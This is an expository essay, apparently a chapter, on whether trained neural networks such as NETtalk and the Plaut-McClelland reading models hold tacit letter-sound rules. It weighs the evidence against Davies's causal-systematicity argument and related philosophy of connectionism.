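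Even with 20 overrides, the connection from B would determine the first sound of only five strings, and the ablation test would still find that those five, and no other regular strings, depend on it. The test shows how many cases depend on a common factor, but it sets no minimum for calling the pattern a rule. A network that learns a spelling system with many exceptions, such as English, may use any of these arrangements or a mixture, and its accuracy will not reveal which.

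## Trained networks that read English aloud

English spelling corresponds to pronunciation systematically, but with many exceptions. The A is long in GAVE, BRAVE and nearly every other word ending in -AVE, but short in HAVE. MINT rhymes with LINT and TINT, but not with PINT. Psychologists call tasks with this mix of patterns and exceptions quasi-regular. Since the 1980s, researchers have trained networks to pronounce thousands of English words. Because these networks learned their weights rather than having a designer set them, we can ask whether training produces one component for each letter-sound rule.

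### NETtalk

NETtalk converts letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave the network a seven-letter window that moves through a text one letter at a time. At each step the network produces the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. When a letter adds no sound of its own, like the H and the E in PHONE, the correct output is a special "continue" symbol.

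Each of the seven places in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent features of speech sounds, such as voicing, and the other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 adjustable weights, counting thresholds. Because the window moves, every B in a text passes through the middle place, where the same 80 connections carry it to the hidden layer whether it begins or ends a word.

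The network learned by back-propagation, first from 1,024 words of a first-grade child's transcribed informal speech. After 50 passes through this text, it produced 95% of the phonemes correctly. Without further training, it scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden units was trained on the 1,000 most common words in a 20,012-word pocket dictionary and reached 98% on them. It then scored 77% on the whole dictionary before any training on the rest, and five passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%.

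These figures are percentages of phonemes, not words. If errors were independent, a network that got about 90% of phonemes right would pronounce a five-phoneme word correctly only about 59% of the time. The 439 words were not all new, since a child who goes on talking presumably repeats many common words. Even so, the network scored 77% on a dictionary in which only one word in twenty was familiar, which shows that much of its learning carried over to new words.

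A version without hidden units reached 82% on the 1,000 common words. Like the direct network for the 125 strings, it only adds up the effects of single letters. That is enough for most phonemes in common English words, but the rest require hidden units.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also argued that NETtalk is too small to be a look-up table for the dictionary. They estimated that each weight needs only about four bits of precision, which makes about 80,000 bits for the network, whereas the dictionary takes up nearly 2,000,000. This argument is good for the dictionary but weaker for the 1,000 common words, which would take up about 100,000 bits at the same rate, and probably fewer, since common words tend to be short. A network of this size might have stored a good part of the shorter list word by word.

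### Grouping the hidden patterns

Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied how NETtalk codes its task by examining a network with 80 hidden units that they had trained to 95% accuracy on the common words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units had an obvious function, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped encode more than one regularity. Because the representation is distributed, looking at single units would not reveal a rule.

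They therefore looked at patterns of activity across all the hidden units. For each letter-sound correspondence in the training words, such as C pronounced /k/, they averaged each hidden unit's activity over all the occurrences. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, one list for each correspondence. A clustering program then joined the most similar lists into groups and those groups into larger ones, forming a tree. The tree's deepest division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Among the vowels, correspondences with the same letter tended to group together, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

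The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the three trees had the same main branches. The researchers concluded that the stable properties of such a network belong to groups of units, not to single units or connections. Davies's test doesn't require two networks to have the same components, so the differences in the weights are not evidence against a tacit rule in any one of them.

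But the trees don't show that one mechanism handles every case of a correspondence. Each list is an average, and an average can look distinctive even when no part of the network contributes to every case. An example is the look-up network in which a hidden unit comes on when at least two of its three letters match. If we average its hidden activity over all 25 strings that begin with B, the 25 units for B-strings average 0.36 each, because each is active for nine of the 25 strings. The other 100 units average 0.04. The pattern for B is easy to recognise, yet no hidden unit is active for all the B-strings. The researchers also sorted the activity by correspondence before they ran the clustering program, so the tree can show which correspondences resemble each other, but not how much the individual cases of C pronounced /k/ have in common.

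Similar activity could still indicate a common cause. An experiment could test this by removing the part of the hidden pattern typical of C pronounced /k/ and checking whether the network loses only that correspondence.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk by adding a random amount to every weight. Amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, even though the average size of the weights was only 0.8. Performance declined gradually as the amounts grew larger, and a moderately damaged network relearned the task much faster than it had first learned it. They inferred that no single unit or connection is essential.

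This rules out a rule held in a single connection, like the one from B to /b/ in the direct network. A rule could still be spread over many connections that each make a small difference, but this result doesn't support that either, because noise in every weight damages every correspondence at once. A selective experiment might start by cutting all 80 connections that leave the middle B. That would probably spoil B and little else, but it would be just as weak as evidence here as it was in the small networks. Many of the 80 also lead to hidden units that stay off for a given word, so not every connection would matter for that word.

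### One network for GAVE and HAVE

NETtalk's designers built it to explore distributed coding in a realistic task and considered it too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network meant to be such a model. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) describes a network that took in a whole one-syllable word at once through 400 input units for spelling and produced its sound on 460 output units, with 200 hidden units between them. After about 150,000 presentations, the network mispronounced 77 of its 2,897 training words, most of them rare exception words.

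The network had no list of rules and no lexicon, meaning no stored entries for individual words. Many psychologists held that readers need rules to pronounce regular words like GAVE and a memory of individual words to pronounce exceptions like HAVE. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that one set of connections can handle both kinds of word.

Seidenberg (2007), in *Connectionist Models of Reading*, explains why this should work. The network uses the same weights for every word, so a change that improves its pronunciation of SAVE also improves GAVE and SALE. The weights thus pick up regularities of several sizes, from a single letter (he notes that initial B always stands for /b/) to a whole ending such as -AVE. They also encode the unusual vowels of HAVE and PINT. But shared weights alone do not meet Davies's condition, which requires some part of the network to account for the /b/ in particular.

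The strongest support for the 1989 network came from the time people take to read a word aloud. Readers are slower with exceptions such as PINT than with regular words, and the difference is greatest for rare words. The psychologist Robert Glushko found in 1979 that readers are also slower with a regular word like MOTH, whose ending is pronounced differently in BOTH, than with MUST, whose ending is always pronounced the same way, although later experiments did not always repeat the result. The network did not produce reading times, so Seidenberg and McClelland used the error in its output instead, and the error was larger for the words that take people longer.

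In the small networks, the regular string BAN also got a weaker response than BEN when the exception BAM used the same connections, but not when BAM had its own hidden unit. Slow responses to MOTH are therefore some evidence that readers do not keep the regular correspondences apart from the exceptions. They are not proof, because separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions could also cause a delay later, by sending conflicting signals to the same output.

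The network's main weakness was reading invented words. In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues tested it on two published lists of pronounceable nonwords, and it got 59% right on one and 51% on the other, compared with 94% and 89% for skilled readers. The scoring was stricter for the network than for the people, but Plaut and colleagues (who include Seidenberg and McClelland) concede that it still performed inadequately after allowing for this. Critics concluded that the network had only approximated a look-up table, so it could pronounce the words it was trained on, regular or not, but hadn't mastered the correspondences between spelling and sound that are needed to read nonwords.

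### A new code for letters and sounds

Plaut and colleagues trace the failure to the way the 1989 network represented spelling. It coded a word by its overlapping triples of letters, and each input unit responded to a random assortment of triples. Leaving aside triples with a blank at either end of the word, GLAD contains GLA and LAD, SPLIT contains SPL, PLI and LIT, and LOG contains only LOG. The letter L stands for /l/ in all three words, but they share no triples, so what the network learned about L in one of them did not carry over to the others. The output had a similar problem because it consisted of triples of sound features.

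In Davies's terms, the code failed the condition of syntactic structure. The spellings that contained L shared no physical property that could trigger a single mechanism for L. Whatever the hidden layer did, the network had to learn the correspondence separately for different contexts.

The new code uses the structure of the syllable. A one-syllable word has one vowel sound, which may have consonants before it (the onset) and after it (the coda). Plaut and colleagues gave the network one set of units for each of these three parts, in both the spelling and the sound. LOG, GLAD and SPLIT now all turn on the same unit for an L before the vowel. The code doesn't record the order of consonants within a part, because English almost always allows only one order. If /s/, /t/ and /r/ all occur before the vowel, for example, they can only form /str/. Extra units reverse the order for the few exceptions,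 such as the endings of CLASP and LAPSE. The spelling units also include letter groups that stand for one sound, such as TH and PH, which turn on along with the units for their separate letters.

The first network in the 1996 paper had 105 spelling units, 100 hidden units and 61 sound units, and Plaut and colleagues trained it on 2,998 words. They report that networks with the new code learned both regular and exception words and read nonwords as well as skilled readers do.

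Plaut and McClelland (1993), in *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, give detailed nonword scores for an earlier network with nearly the same code. The network misread only 10 of its training words, all rare exceptions. They tested it on nonwords derived from regular words, nonwords derived from exceptions, and a longer list that includes some odd spellings, such as JINJE. They counted a pronunciation as correct if it followed the standard letter-sound correspondences.

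| Nonwords | Example | People | 1993 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from regular words | HEAN (from DEAN) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Derived from exception words | HEAF (from DEAF) | 78.3% | 69.8% |
| Longer list | FRANE | 88.6% | 88.8% |

The low scores in the second row are partly due to scoring that counts any answer that breaks the standard correspondences as an error. For example, a reader who rhymes GROOK with TOOK is marked wrong because OO more usually sounds as it does in BOOT, even though nearly all words in -OOK rhyme with TOOK. Among the answers to this list that broke the correspondences, 80% of people's and 84% of the network's matched the way some real word pronounces the same ending. When Plaut and McClelland accepted such answers, only about 4% of people's responses and 5% of the network's were wrong.

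The new scores undermine the claim that no single network can read both exceptions and nonwords. They are weaker evidence that a network learns the letter-sound rules on its own, because the designers had already divided words into onset, vowel and coda and decided which letter groups count as units. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that giving a beginner a complete code for spelling is questionable, since children must develop theirs while they learn to read. Unlike the 1996 networks, the 1993 network was also trained on single correspondences, such as a B on its own with the sound /b/, in imitation of what many children learn at school.

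Max Coltheart, a leading critic of the 1989 network, had pointed out that a program that learns explicit letter-sound rules read nonwords much better than the network did after training on the same words. Plaut and colleagues replied that the program had much knowledge about spelling built into it. Their own code also has such knowledge built in, though less of it.

### What happens when part of a word fades

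The 1993 network produced its answer gradually. Its hidden units and sound units also sent signals back to each other and among themselves, so their activity kept changing until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which the network settles into it.

When the network read a nonword such as MAVE, it usually didn't drift into the pronunciation of a similar word, such as GAVE, MOVE or MAKE. Plaut and McClelland carried out three analyses to find out why, because attractors, which help a network complete or clean up familiar patterns, might be expected to pull nonwords towards the pronunciations of familiar words.

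In the first, they measured how much each part of a word's pronunciation depends on each part of its spelling. They took a word that the network read correctly and gradually reduced the activity of the units for one part of the spelling, such as the onset, running the network again at each level. The boundary is the level at which at least one sound in a given part of the pronunciation first became wrong. A boundary of 1 means the letters have to be fully active for the sound to be right, and a boundary of 0 means the sound stays right even when the letters are absent. The table gives the average boundaries for a standard set of regular and exception words.

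| Part of the spelling that fades | Onset sound | Vowel sound | Coda sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular words: onset | 0.491 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Regular words: vowel | 0.000 | 0.439 | 0.023 |
| Regular words: coda | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.570 |
| Exception words: onset | 0.520 | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| Exception words: vowel | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.044 |
| Exception words: coda | 0.012 | 0.428 | 0.503 |

In regular words, each part of the sound depends almost entirely on the matching part of the spelling. The G in GAVE can fade out completely without disturbing the sound of the rest of the word. Plaut and McClelland call the attractors for these words componential, because the basin for the whole word is the overlap of three basins, one for each part. The network can therefore combine the basin for M with those for the rest of GAVE to read MAVE, even though that combination was never presented to it.

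In exception words, the vowel sound depends on the whole spelling. If the P of PINT fades to less than about half its strength, the network is likely to get the vowel wrong, presumably because what remains looks like MINT or LINT. Most exception words are irregular only in the vowel, and in this network their onset and coda sounds depend on their own letters almost as exclusively as in regular words. For example, the /p/ of PINT is as independent of the other letters as the /m/ of MINT.

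The same measurement can be made on the untrained networks for the 125 strings. In the direct network, /b/ turns off when the activity of B falls to 0.5, and the other two sounds don't change. The boundaries are 0.5 where letter and sound match and 0 everywhere else, much like the 1993 network's boundaries for regular words. In the plain look-up network, the hidden unit for BIN needs a total of more than 2.5, so it turns off when any one letter falls to 0.5. All three sounds then disappear, so all nine boundaries are 0.5. The 1993 network clearly doesn't treat regular words this way.

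The measurement cannot exclude every kind of look-up table, though. In the version that needs only two matching letters, each hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output is the most active sound. When the B of BIN falls to 0.5, only the hidden units for BIN, DIN, FIN, PIN and TIN stay on. Each supports a different first sound, so no first sound is the most active, but all five support /i/ and /n/. The boundaries are again 0.5 where letter and sound match and 0 elsewhere, as in the direct network, even though no hidden unit is active for all the B-strings. Componential attractors therefore show that the network's output depends on its input part by part, as Andrews's third sense of "rule" requires, but not that the network uses one mechanism for each part.

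### Inside the hidden layer

Plaut and McClelland recognised that fading the letters reveals little about how the hidden units produce the result. Training might have divided the network in two, with some hidden units for the regular correspondences and others for the exceptions. Their second analysis tested this by removing the 100 hidden units one at a time and counting, for each, how many exception words and how many nonwords had a clearly larger error without it.

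If the network had used separate hidden units for exceptions and nonwords, units that mattered for many exceptions should have mattered for few nonwords. Instead, units that mattered for more exceptions tended to matter for more nonwords (the correlation between the two counts was 0.43). This is good evidence against a clean division of the hidden layer. It is less informative about individual rules, because the counts combine all nonwords, whatever letters they contain. A unit that mattered only for strings with an initial B would have looked like any other unit of moderate importance.

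The third analysis comes closest to Davies's question. Plaut and McClelland measured what each part of the spelling adds to the hidden pattern by comparing the pattern for the whole word with the pattern for the word without that part. They then compared this contribution with the pattern that the same letters produce alone. If M always had the same effect on the hidden units, its contribution in MINT would match its effect in isolation, and the correlation between the two would be 1.

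The average correlation for onsets was 0.78 in regular words and 0.73 in exception words. It was 0.73 and 0.64 for codas, and about 0.70 in both kinds of word for vowels. The differences for onsets and codas are statistically reliable but small, and the two kinds of word overlap a great deal. The network therefore doesn't treat exceptions as wholes unrelated to their letters. Plaut and McClelland suggest that the hidden layer carries information both about each part of the spelling and about how the parts combine, and that the sound units use the information about combinations for the exceptions.

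In the small network that sent B and D through two shared hidden units, B's contribution was the same whatever letters followed. In the 1993 network, a letter's contribution is largely the same from one word to another, but neighbouring letters alter it somewhat, even in regular words. Whether "largely the same" is enough for a single common factor depends on how strictly we read Davies's condition. The correlations are also averages over many letters, and they compare patterns of activity without intervening on them, so they are consistent with a component for initial B but don't isolate one.

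### A lexicon beside a list of rules

According to the rival theory, readers have two separate routes from print to sound. In *DRC*, Coltheart, Rastle and colleagues (2001) turned this theory into a computer program, the dual route cascaded model. One route looks up a familiar word's pronunciation in a lexicon. The other converts letters into phonemes from left to right using stored rules, such as one that turns TH into a single sound. Both routes send activity to the same phoneme units. They agree on GAVE but conflict over the vowel in HAVE, and resolving the conflict takes time, which would explain why readers are slow to pronounce exceptions. The lexicon has no entry for MAVE, so a correct pronunciation has to come from the rules.

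The model performs two laboratory tasks: reading aloud and deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Coltheart and colleagues report that many of the variables that affect people's response times affect the model's in exactly the same way, including some that other models do not reproduce. Their model can also account for part of the influence of real words on nonwords, because a nonword slightly activates the lexical entries for words that look like it.

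The theory's best evidence comes from acquired dyslexia, the loss of reading ability after brain damage. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise two much-discussed patients. MP, who had surface dyslexia, read nonwords perfectly but got only 40% of irregular words right, and did worst on the rare ones. MP's errors followed the letter-sound rules, so FLOOD became "flude". MP also took STAKE to mean a piece of meat, as though MP had to work out its meaning from its sound. WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 93 of 100 nouns but only 2 of 20 nonwords, and often turned a nonword into a similar word, such as COBE into "comb". WB could name letters but could not give their sounds.

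If readers have two routes, both cases are easy to explain. MP has lost much of the lexicon and kept the rules, while WB has lost the rules and kept the lexicon. Each patient can do what the other can't, so the difference can't be explained by one task being harder. MP also resembles the small network that pronounced BAM by the rule after losing its separate hidden unit for BAM. Plaut and colleagues note that some children who have always had trouble reading also show one of the two patterns.

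The dual-route model has rules in the strict sense, because it has a list of them and a procedure for applying them. Yet deleting a rule need not change how the model pronounces familiar words. If we deleted the rule for B, the model should fail on the first sound of a nonword such as BINT, but its lexicon would still supply the whole pronunciation of BIN. Removing the connections from B in a network without stored rules could affect familiar words more, if the network had no substitute for those connections.

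### The single-network reply

Those who defend a single network accept the patients' scores but deny that they reveal a lexicon and a list of rules. In the framework that Plaut and colleagues adopt, a reader can also get from spelling to sound by way of meaning. Plaut and colleagues first tried to reproduce surface dyslexia by damaging a network that linked only spelling and sound, with limited success. They had more success with a network that had learned to pronounce words with support from their meanings.

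In the proposed explanation, words differ in how much they rely on each of the two pathways. The connections between spelling and sound handle regular words easily because training on other words strengthens the same patterns. Rare exceptions benefit little from training on other words, so they come to depend more on meaning. If brain damage weakens the support from meaning, the reading of rare exceptions should be impaired most, and the remaining pathway should tend to give them regular pronunciations, as in MP's errors. Defenders of this approach attribute phonological dyslexia to a general impairment in handling speech sounds, which should impair the reading of nonwords most because they have neither a familiar sound nor a meaning to help the reader.

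This theory also has two routes, but Plaut and colleagues argue that it differs from dual-route theory in what the routes contain. In their framework, neither pathway has rules or entries for whole words, and the pathway from spelling to sound can pronounce every kind of string, including exceptions. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether regular words and exceptions use different mechanisms to get from spelling to sound, rather than about the number of routes.

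Simulations of brain damage have not settled the matter for either side. In *Computational modelling of phonological dyslexia*, researchers damaged the dual-route model to imitate three patients. Damage to the rule route and to phoneme processing reproduced the general features of the disorder, including poor reading of nonwords and much better reading of real words. But no single kind of damage matched all three patients, and for one the researchers had to add noise to the phoneme units, which both routes use. So even in the dual-route model, that patient's trouble with nonwords was not simply a loss of rules.

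Patients also relearn after an injury, as NETtalk did after damage to its weights. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a copy of the 1996 network and retrained it to see whether recovery could help produce the pattern of surface dyslexia, in which rare exceptions suffer most. If it can, a patient's scores may partly reflect how the reading system reorganised itself after the injury, so we can't infer its original components directly from the scores.

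The reading losses of MP and WB also don't answer Davies's question. MP could no longer read many exception words, and WB could no longer read nearly all nonwords, whichever letters the words contained. These losses are evidence about whether the reading system keeps regularities and exceptions apart, but not about whether it has one component for initial B and another for initial D. Evidence for separate B and D components would be a reader or network that lost the first sound of BINT, BIN and BUS together but could still begin DINT and DIN.

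## Davies's argument that distributed networks have rules only approximately

In 1989, the year Seidenberg and McClelland published their reading network, Davies gave reasons to doubt that anyone would find such separate components in a network with distributed codes. His argument starts from the definition of tacit knowledge and how distributed codes work, so if it succeeds, it applies to every network of that kind, however well the network performs.

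### From one rule to one shared property

Davies uses Evans's example of a language with a hundred sentences, which can be described by a list theory with a hundred axioms or a structured theory with twenty. He defines tacit knowledge of a theory as a causal structure in the speaker that mirrors the theory's derivations. In the structured theory, the axiom for the name "a" appears in ten derivations, so a speaker who tacitly knows the theory must have one state that helps cause all ten corresponding interpretations.

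A theory's derivations must match the causes of the speaker's interpretations exactly, so even one memorised sentence breaks the match. Suppose a speaker uses one state to interpret nine of the sentences with "a" but has memorised the meaning of "Fa" (John is bald) as a whole. The structured theory is almost correct for this speaker, but a theory with a separate axiom for "Fa" describes the speaker more accurately.

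Davies concludes that strict causal systematicity requires syntactic structure, because a physical mechanism can't respond directly to what "a" refers to. All ten inputs must share a physical property that engages the same state.

Davies's inference holds for a common factor that operates on the inputs directly, but not for one that begins further inside the system. For example, ten detectors, each tuned to one whole sentence, could all send signals to a single unit that supplies the reference to John. That unit would take part in all ten transitions, although the inputs would share no property except that each sets off one of the detectors. The system would work as a list up to that unit, so a sentence with an eleventh predicate would need an eleventh detector.

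### Coffee in a cup, a flask and a tin

Davies drew on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky for his claim about distributed codes. A traditional program represents coffee with a symbol that is the same in every context. Berkeley explains in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* that Smolensky proposed in 1988 that a network typically represents coffee with many "subsymbols", the activities of single units. These units encode finer features than the concepts we use to describe the task, a mismatch Smolensky called the dimension shift.

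Smolensky found a network's pattern for coffee by subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee. The result is the pattern for coffee in a cup, because the same subtraction with another container leaves a different pattern. Budding illustrates this with the phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", which are likely to have different patterns even though both contain the word "coffee". The patterns for coffee have only a family resemblance, meaning that each is like some of the others but they need not all share a feature.

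A toy network shows why this matters for Davies's condition. It has four feature units, each connected with weight 1 to a coffee output unit with a threshold of 1.5.

| Input | Hot | Liquid | Brown | Strong smell | Total at the coffee unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in an open cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Coffee in a sealed flask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ground coffee in a tin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

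The output unit comes on in all three cases. If we cut the connection from "hot", the flask's total drops to 1 and the network no longer recognises its contents, but the cup still gives 3 and the tin still gives 2. The other three connections are no better. The connections that carry signals for the cup overlap with those for the flask and with those for the tin, but the flask and the tin have none in common. (A network that had to tell coffee from soup would need many more features, which could overlap in the same way.)

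If the patterns for "a" in the hundred-sentence language vary in this way from one predicate to the next, the weights used in the ten transitions overlap without forming one common factor. The structured theory would then describe the network's causal organisation only roughly, and to say that the network tacitly knows the theory would be, in Davies's words, "at best, approximately correct". He also described the result as a failure of modularity, meaning that the processing in a distributed network doesn't divide into separate parts that match the theory's separate axioms. This failure is at the level of units and weights, which Davies places between cognitive processing and nerve cells.

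### Fodor and Pylyshyn on structured thought

The argument resembles one that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had published a year earlier in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observe that mental abilities come in groups. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical explanation is that thoughts are built from inner symbols, and these two thoughts contain the same three symbols in different arrangements. A system can also use these parts to make inferences. It can get from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing only one part.

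Fodor and Pylyshyn call this pattern of abilities systematicity. They take it as strong evidence that mental representations have a syntax, often called a language of thought, and that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world. They accept that a network might implement a classical system at a lower level, as silicon chips implement a computer program.

Davies connected his own argument to theirs because both go from a form of systematicity to syntactically structured representations. If human thinking is strictly causally systematic, the states involved in it must have syntactic properties. On his account, networks with distributed codes lack those properties, so they would be poor models of human thinking. This conclusion depends on human thinking being strictly systematic, which the argument gives us no reason to believe.

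Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity concerns which thoughts a person can have, while Davies's concerns the causes of transitions between states. The look-up network whose hidden units need only two matching letters has systematic abilities, since it can pronounce BIN without training on it, but no single hidden unit helps process all the B-strings. One can therefore accept that thought is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense without accepting that it is causally systematic. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) accepts that thought is systematic in their sense and holds that connectionism must explain systematic abilities to be an adequate alternative to a language of thought.

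Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubt that the dimension shift is specific to networks. They point out that classical theorists have long analysed speech sounds, visual scenes and word meanings into finer features. The small reading network that codes /b/ as a voiced labial stop supports their point. Although its features are finer than a letter, the same three connections operate in every string that begins with B, so the network satisfies Davies's condition exactly. A finer code is a problem for a rule only if the features vary with context.

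### Identical letters and varying hidden patterns

In several of the reading networks, the inputs don't vary with context. NETtalk's unit for a middle B and Plaut and colleagues' unit for an L before the vowel respond the same way whatever the other letters are. These networks have syntactic structure at the input, unlike the 1989 network, which represents letters in triples. Davies's argument applies to them only if it is about what happens after the input layer.

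The hidden patterns do vary, but a single cause can produce different patterns in different contexts. Suppose a hidden unit's activity is 1/(1 + e^−net), where net is its total input, and an active B adds 2 to that total. In one word the other letters contribute −1, so B raises the total from −1 to 1 and the activity from 0.27 to 0.73. In another they contribute 2, so B raises the total from 2 to 4 and the activity only from 0.88 to 0.98. Smolensky's subtraction gives B a contribution of 0.46 in the first word and 0.10 in the second. The connection from B has the same weight and carries the same signal in both words. The contributions differ because the activity curve flattens out at high totals.

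Plaut and McClelland used much the same subtraction to compare hidden patterns. They found a correlation of 0.78 between an onset's effect in a regular word and its effect alone. We might expect this if constant weights fed units with nonlinear responses, but also if a letter depended on partly different hidden units in different words, so we can't tell from the correlation which is the case.

The connections from the hidden units to the sound units fit Davies's argument better. The sound units receive the activity of the hidden units, not the signal from B. If B makes a large difference to one set of hidden units in BIN and to another in BUS, the connections that produce the /b/ may overlap only partly, as they did for the cup, the flask and the tin. The network would then have a common factor for B in its first set of connections but perhaps not in its second.

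### Different patterns with the same effect

Davies's argument also depends on the assumption that patterns with only a family resemblance share no property to which the next layer could respond. This is not always true. Suppose that two hidden units have the activities (1, 0.2) for coffee in a cup and (1, −0.3) for coffee in a flask, and that their connections to an output unit have the weights (1, 0). The output unit's total input is 1 in both cases. The patterns differ only in the activity of the second unit, which has no effect on the output because its connection has a weight of 0. An activity of 1 in the first unit is a syntactic property in Davies's sense, and the connection from that unit is a common factor.

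It is less clear what to say when every unit differs. Take the patterns (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.1) and the weights (0.6, 0.8). The totals are

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.

Each unit's activity differs between the two patterns, but the patterns extend equally far in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting this shared part from each pattern reduces both totals to 0. But if the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, cutting the connection from the first unit leaves totals of 0.4 and 0.88, so only the first pattern loses its output. Cutting the connection from the second unit instead leaves totals of 0.6 and 0.12, so only the second pattern loses its output.

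Because of the look-up network, we required earlier that every connection in a common factor make a difference in every case. These two connections don't meet that requirement. But unlike the look-up network's connections, both carry signals in both cases, and they respond to the same direction. It seems reasonable to count the direction as a common factor here, but not the individual connections.

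A shared direction is not always evidence of a rule, because in a large network we can find a direction for almost any group of inputs. Suppose we record 100 patterns over 100 hidden units, and none of the patterns is a weighted sum of the others. For any subset of these patterns, some set of weights gives each pattern in the subset a total of 1 and every other pattern a total of 0. We could therefore find a direction for the words that begin with B, but also for a random selection of words. A better test is to find the direction using some of the B-words and check whether it also picks out other B-words. The evidence would be stronger still if several later parts of the network depended on the same direction for different purposes.

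Berkeley describes a trained network whose hidden units did develop a shared property. He and his colleagues trained it on 576 short logical arguments to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. The network had fourteen input units, ten hidden units and three output units. The activities of many hidden units fell into distinct bands. One unit had three bands, with average activities of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82, which corresponded exactly to the connectives "or", "if … then" and "not both … and".

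Valid arguments of the form modus ponens ("if A then B; A; therefore B") always put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands, whichever letters they contained. No single input unit could have marked all these arguments as valid, because validity depends on whether the letters in different places match. The common property therefore first appeared in the hidden layer, where each unit's activity stayed within a band but was not identical for every argument. Because the output units respond to exact activities, we can treat the bands as the property that matters only if we know that moving an activity within its band leaves the answer unchanged, which sorting the activities into bands doesn't establish.

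### Schröder's objections

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that if many distributed networks fail the strict condition, Davies's criterion groups them with look-up tables, which he considers counterintuitive. The two look-up networks for the 125 strings show why one might agree. In the version that needs only two matching letters, each hidden unit serves several B-strings and the network can pronounce new strings. The plain version has neither feature. Yet both networks fail a strict test for a hidden unit common to all 25 B-strings.

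Davies could answer that his word "approximately" already separates the two, since the rule for B doesn't even approximately describe the plain table's causal organisation. That seems right, but his definition of tacit knowledge gives no way to measure how close a network comes. Schröder's remedy is a revised account of causal systematicity, which he links to the idea that a single physical state can underlie several dispositions. For instance, the free electrons in copper make it conduct both heat and electricity well. In a network, the same weights might underlie a disposition to pronounce initial B as /b/ and another to pronounce initial D as /d/. This happens in the network that sends both letters through two shared hidden units, because the connections from those units to the sounds serve both rules.

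An account along these lines needs a limit, because a look-up table as a whole also underlies all its dispositions. One possible limit is to keep half of Davies's test, requiring the same connections to be at work in every case that a rule covers but allowing them to be at work in other cases too. The shared hidden units would pass this weaker test, but the plain look-up table would still fail it.

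Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of syntax is too weak to support an inference from causal systematicity to a language of thought. The diameter of the coins in the coin sorter is a syntactic property in Davies's sense, but a coin doesn't consist of symbols that one could rearrange to make another coin. Fodor and Pylyshyn require representations with parts that combine. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* goes further and requires an inner language that can express at least as much as a natural language. A mechanism could satisfy Davies's condition and still fall far short of either standard.

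Schröder also charges that Davies's argument for the causal systematicity of thought assumes what it has to prove. If he is right on both counts, Davies largely loses the link with Fodor and Pylyshyn. He could still argue that certain networks lack strict tacit knowledge of certain rules, but he would have no argument that human thinking has a structure such networks can't provide.

Schröder's most radical suggestion is that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without causing anything. A fragile glass really has a disposition to break, but one might say that the bonds between its molecules, rather than the disposition, cause it to break. Similarly, a network might really have the disposition that the rule for B describes, while the cause of each pronunciation is a mass of weights with no part that corresponds to the rule.

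This move weakens the reply to Quine, which relied on a single cause for many responses. If a rule can be real without such a cause, we need another way to distinguish it from a convenient description. Hahn and Chater (1998) offer a possible one in *Understanding "Rules"*. They say a rule is causally efficacious if our best explanation of the behaviour, in terms of representations and procedures, refers to the rule. Besides correct answers, the evidence can include the speed of learning, which cases are hard and how well the system tolerates noisy examples.

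Hahn and Chater's notion of a rule is stricter than Davies's because it requires an inner statement of the regularity. In their example, an English speaker might form the past tense of an invented verb such as "spling" by applying stored rules or by copying the most similar verb they know. Copying works because similar-sounding verbs tend to have similar past tenses, so it reflects the regularity without extracting it. The two-match look-up network pronounces new strings in much the same way. Whether we also credit it with a tacit rule depends on whether the rule explains anything about the network that the overlap between new and stored strings doesn't.

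*Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, argues that networks cannot implement tacit rules as it defines them. It also rejects the common view that networks lack explicit rules.

### Nearby inputs instead of identical ones

Budding accepts Davies's other conditions but argues that his definition of syntactic structure is too demanding for large language models. She replaces it with a weaker condition that requires a model to place inputs with similar meanings in nearby regions of its vector space. The inputs don't need to share an identical property. In her view, the embedding layer meets this condition because it gives similar words similar vectors, and this nearness leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways. As evidence that the processing is shared, she cites experiments that edit a model's stored facts, though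 she grants that it is difficult to confirm that the pathways are identical.

The weaker condition isn't needed for single words. A standard embedding layer ignores context, so "coffee", if it is one token, starts with exactly the same vector in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Some models add a vector for the token's position, but that vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words. At this stage the model has what Davies thought distributed networks lacked, even though the vector is a distributed code. The patterns for "coffee" diverge only in later layers.

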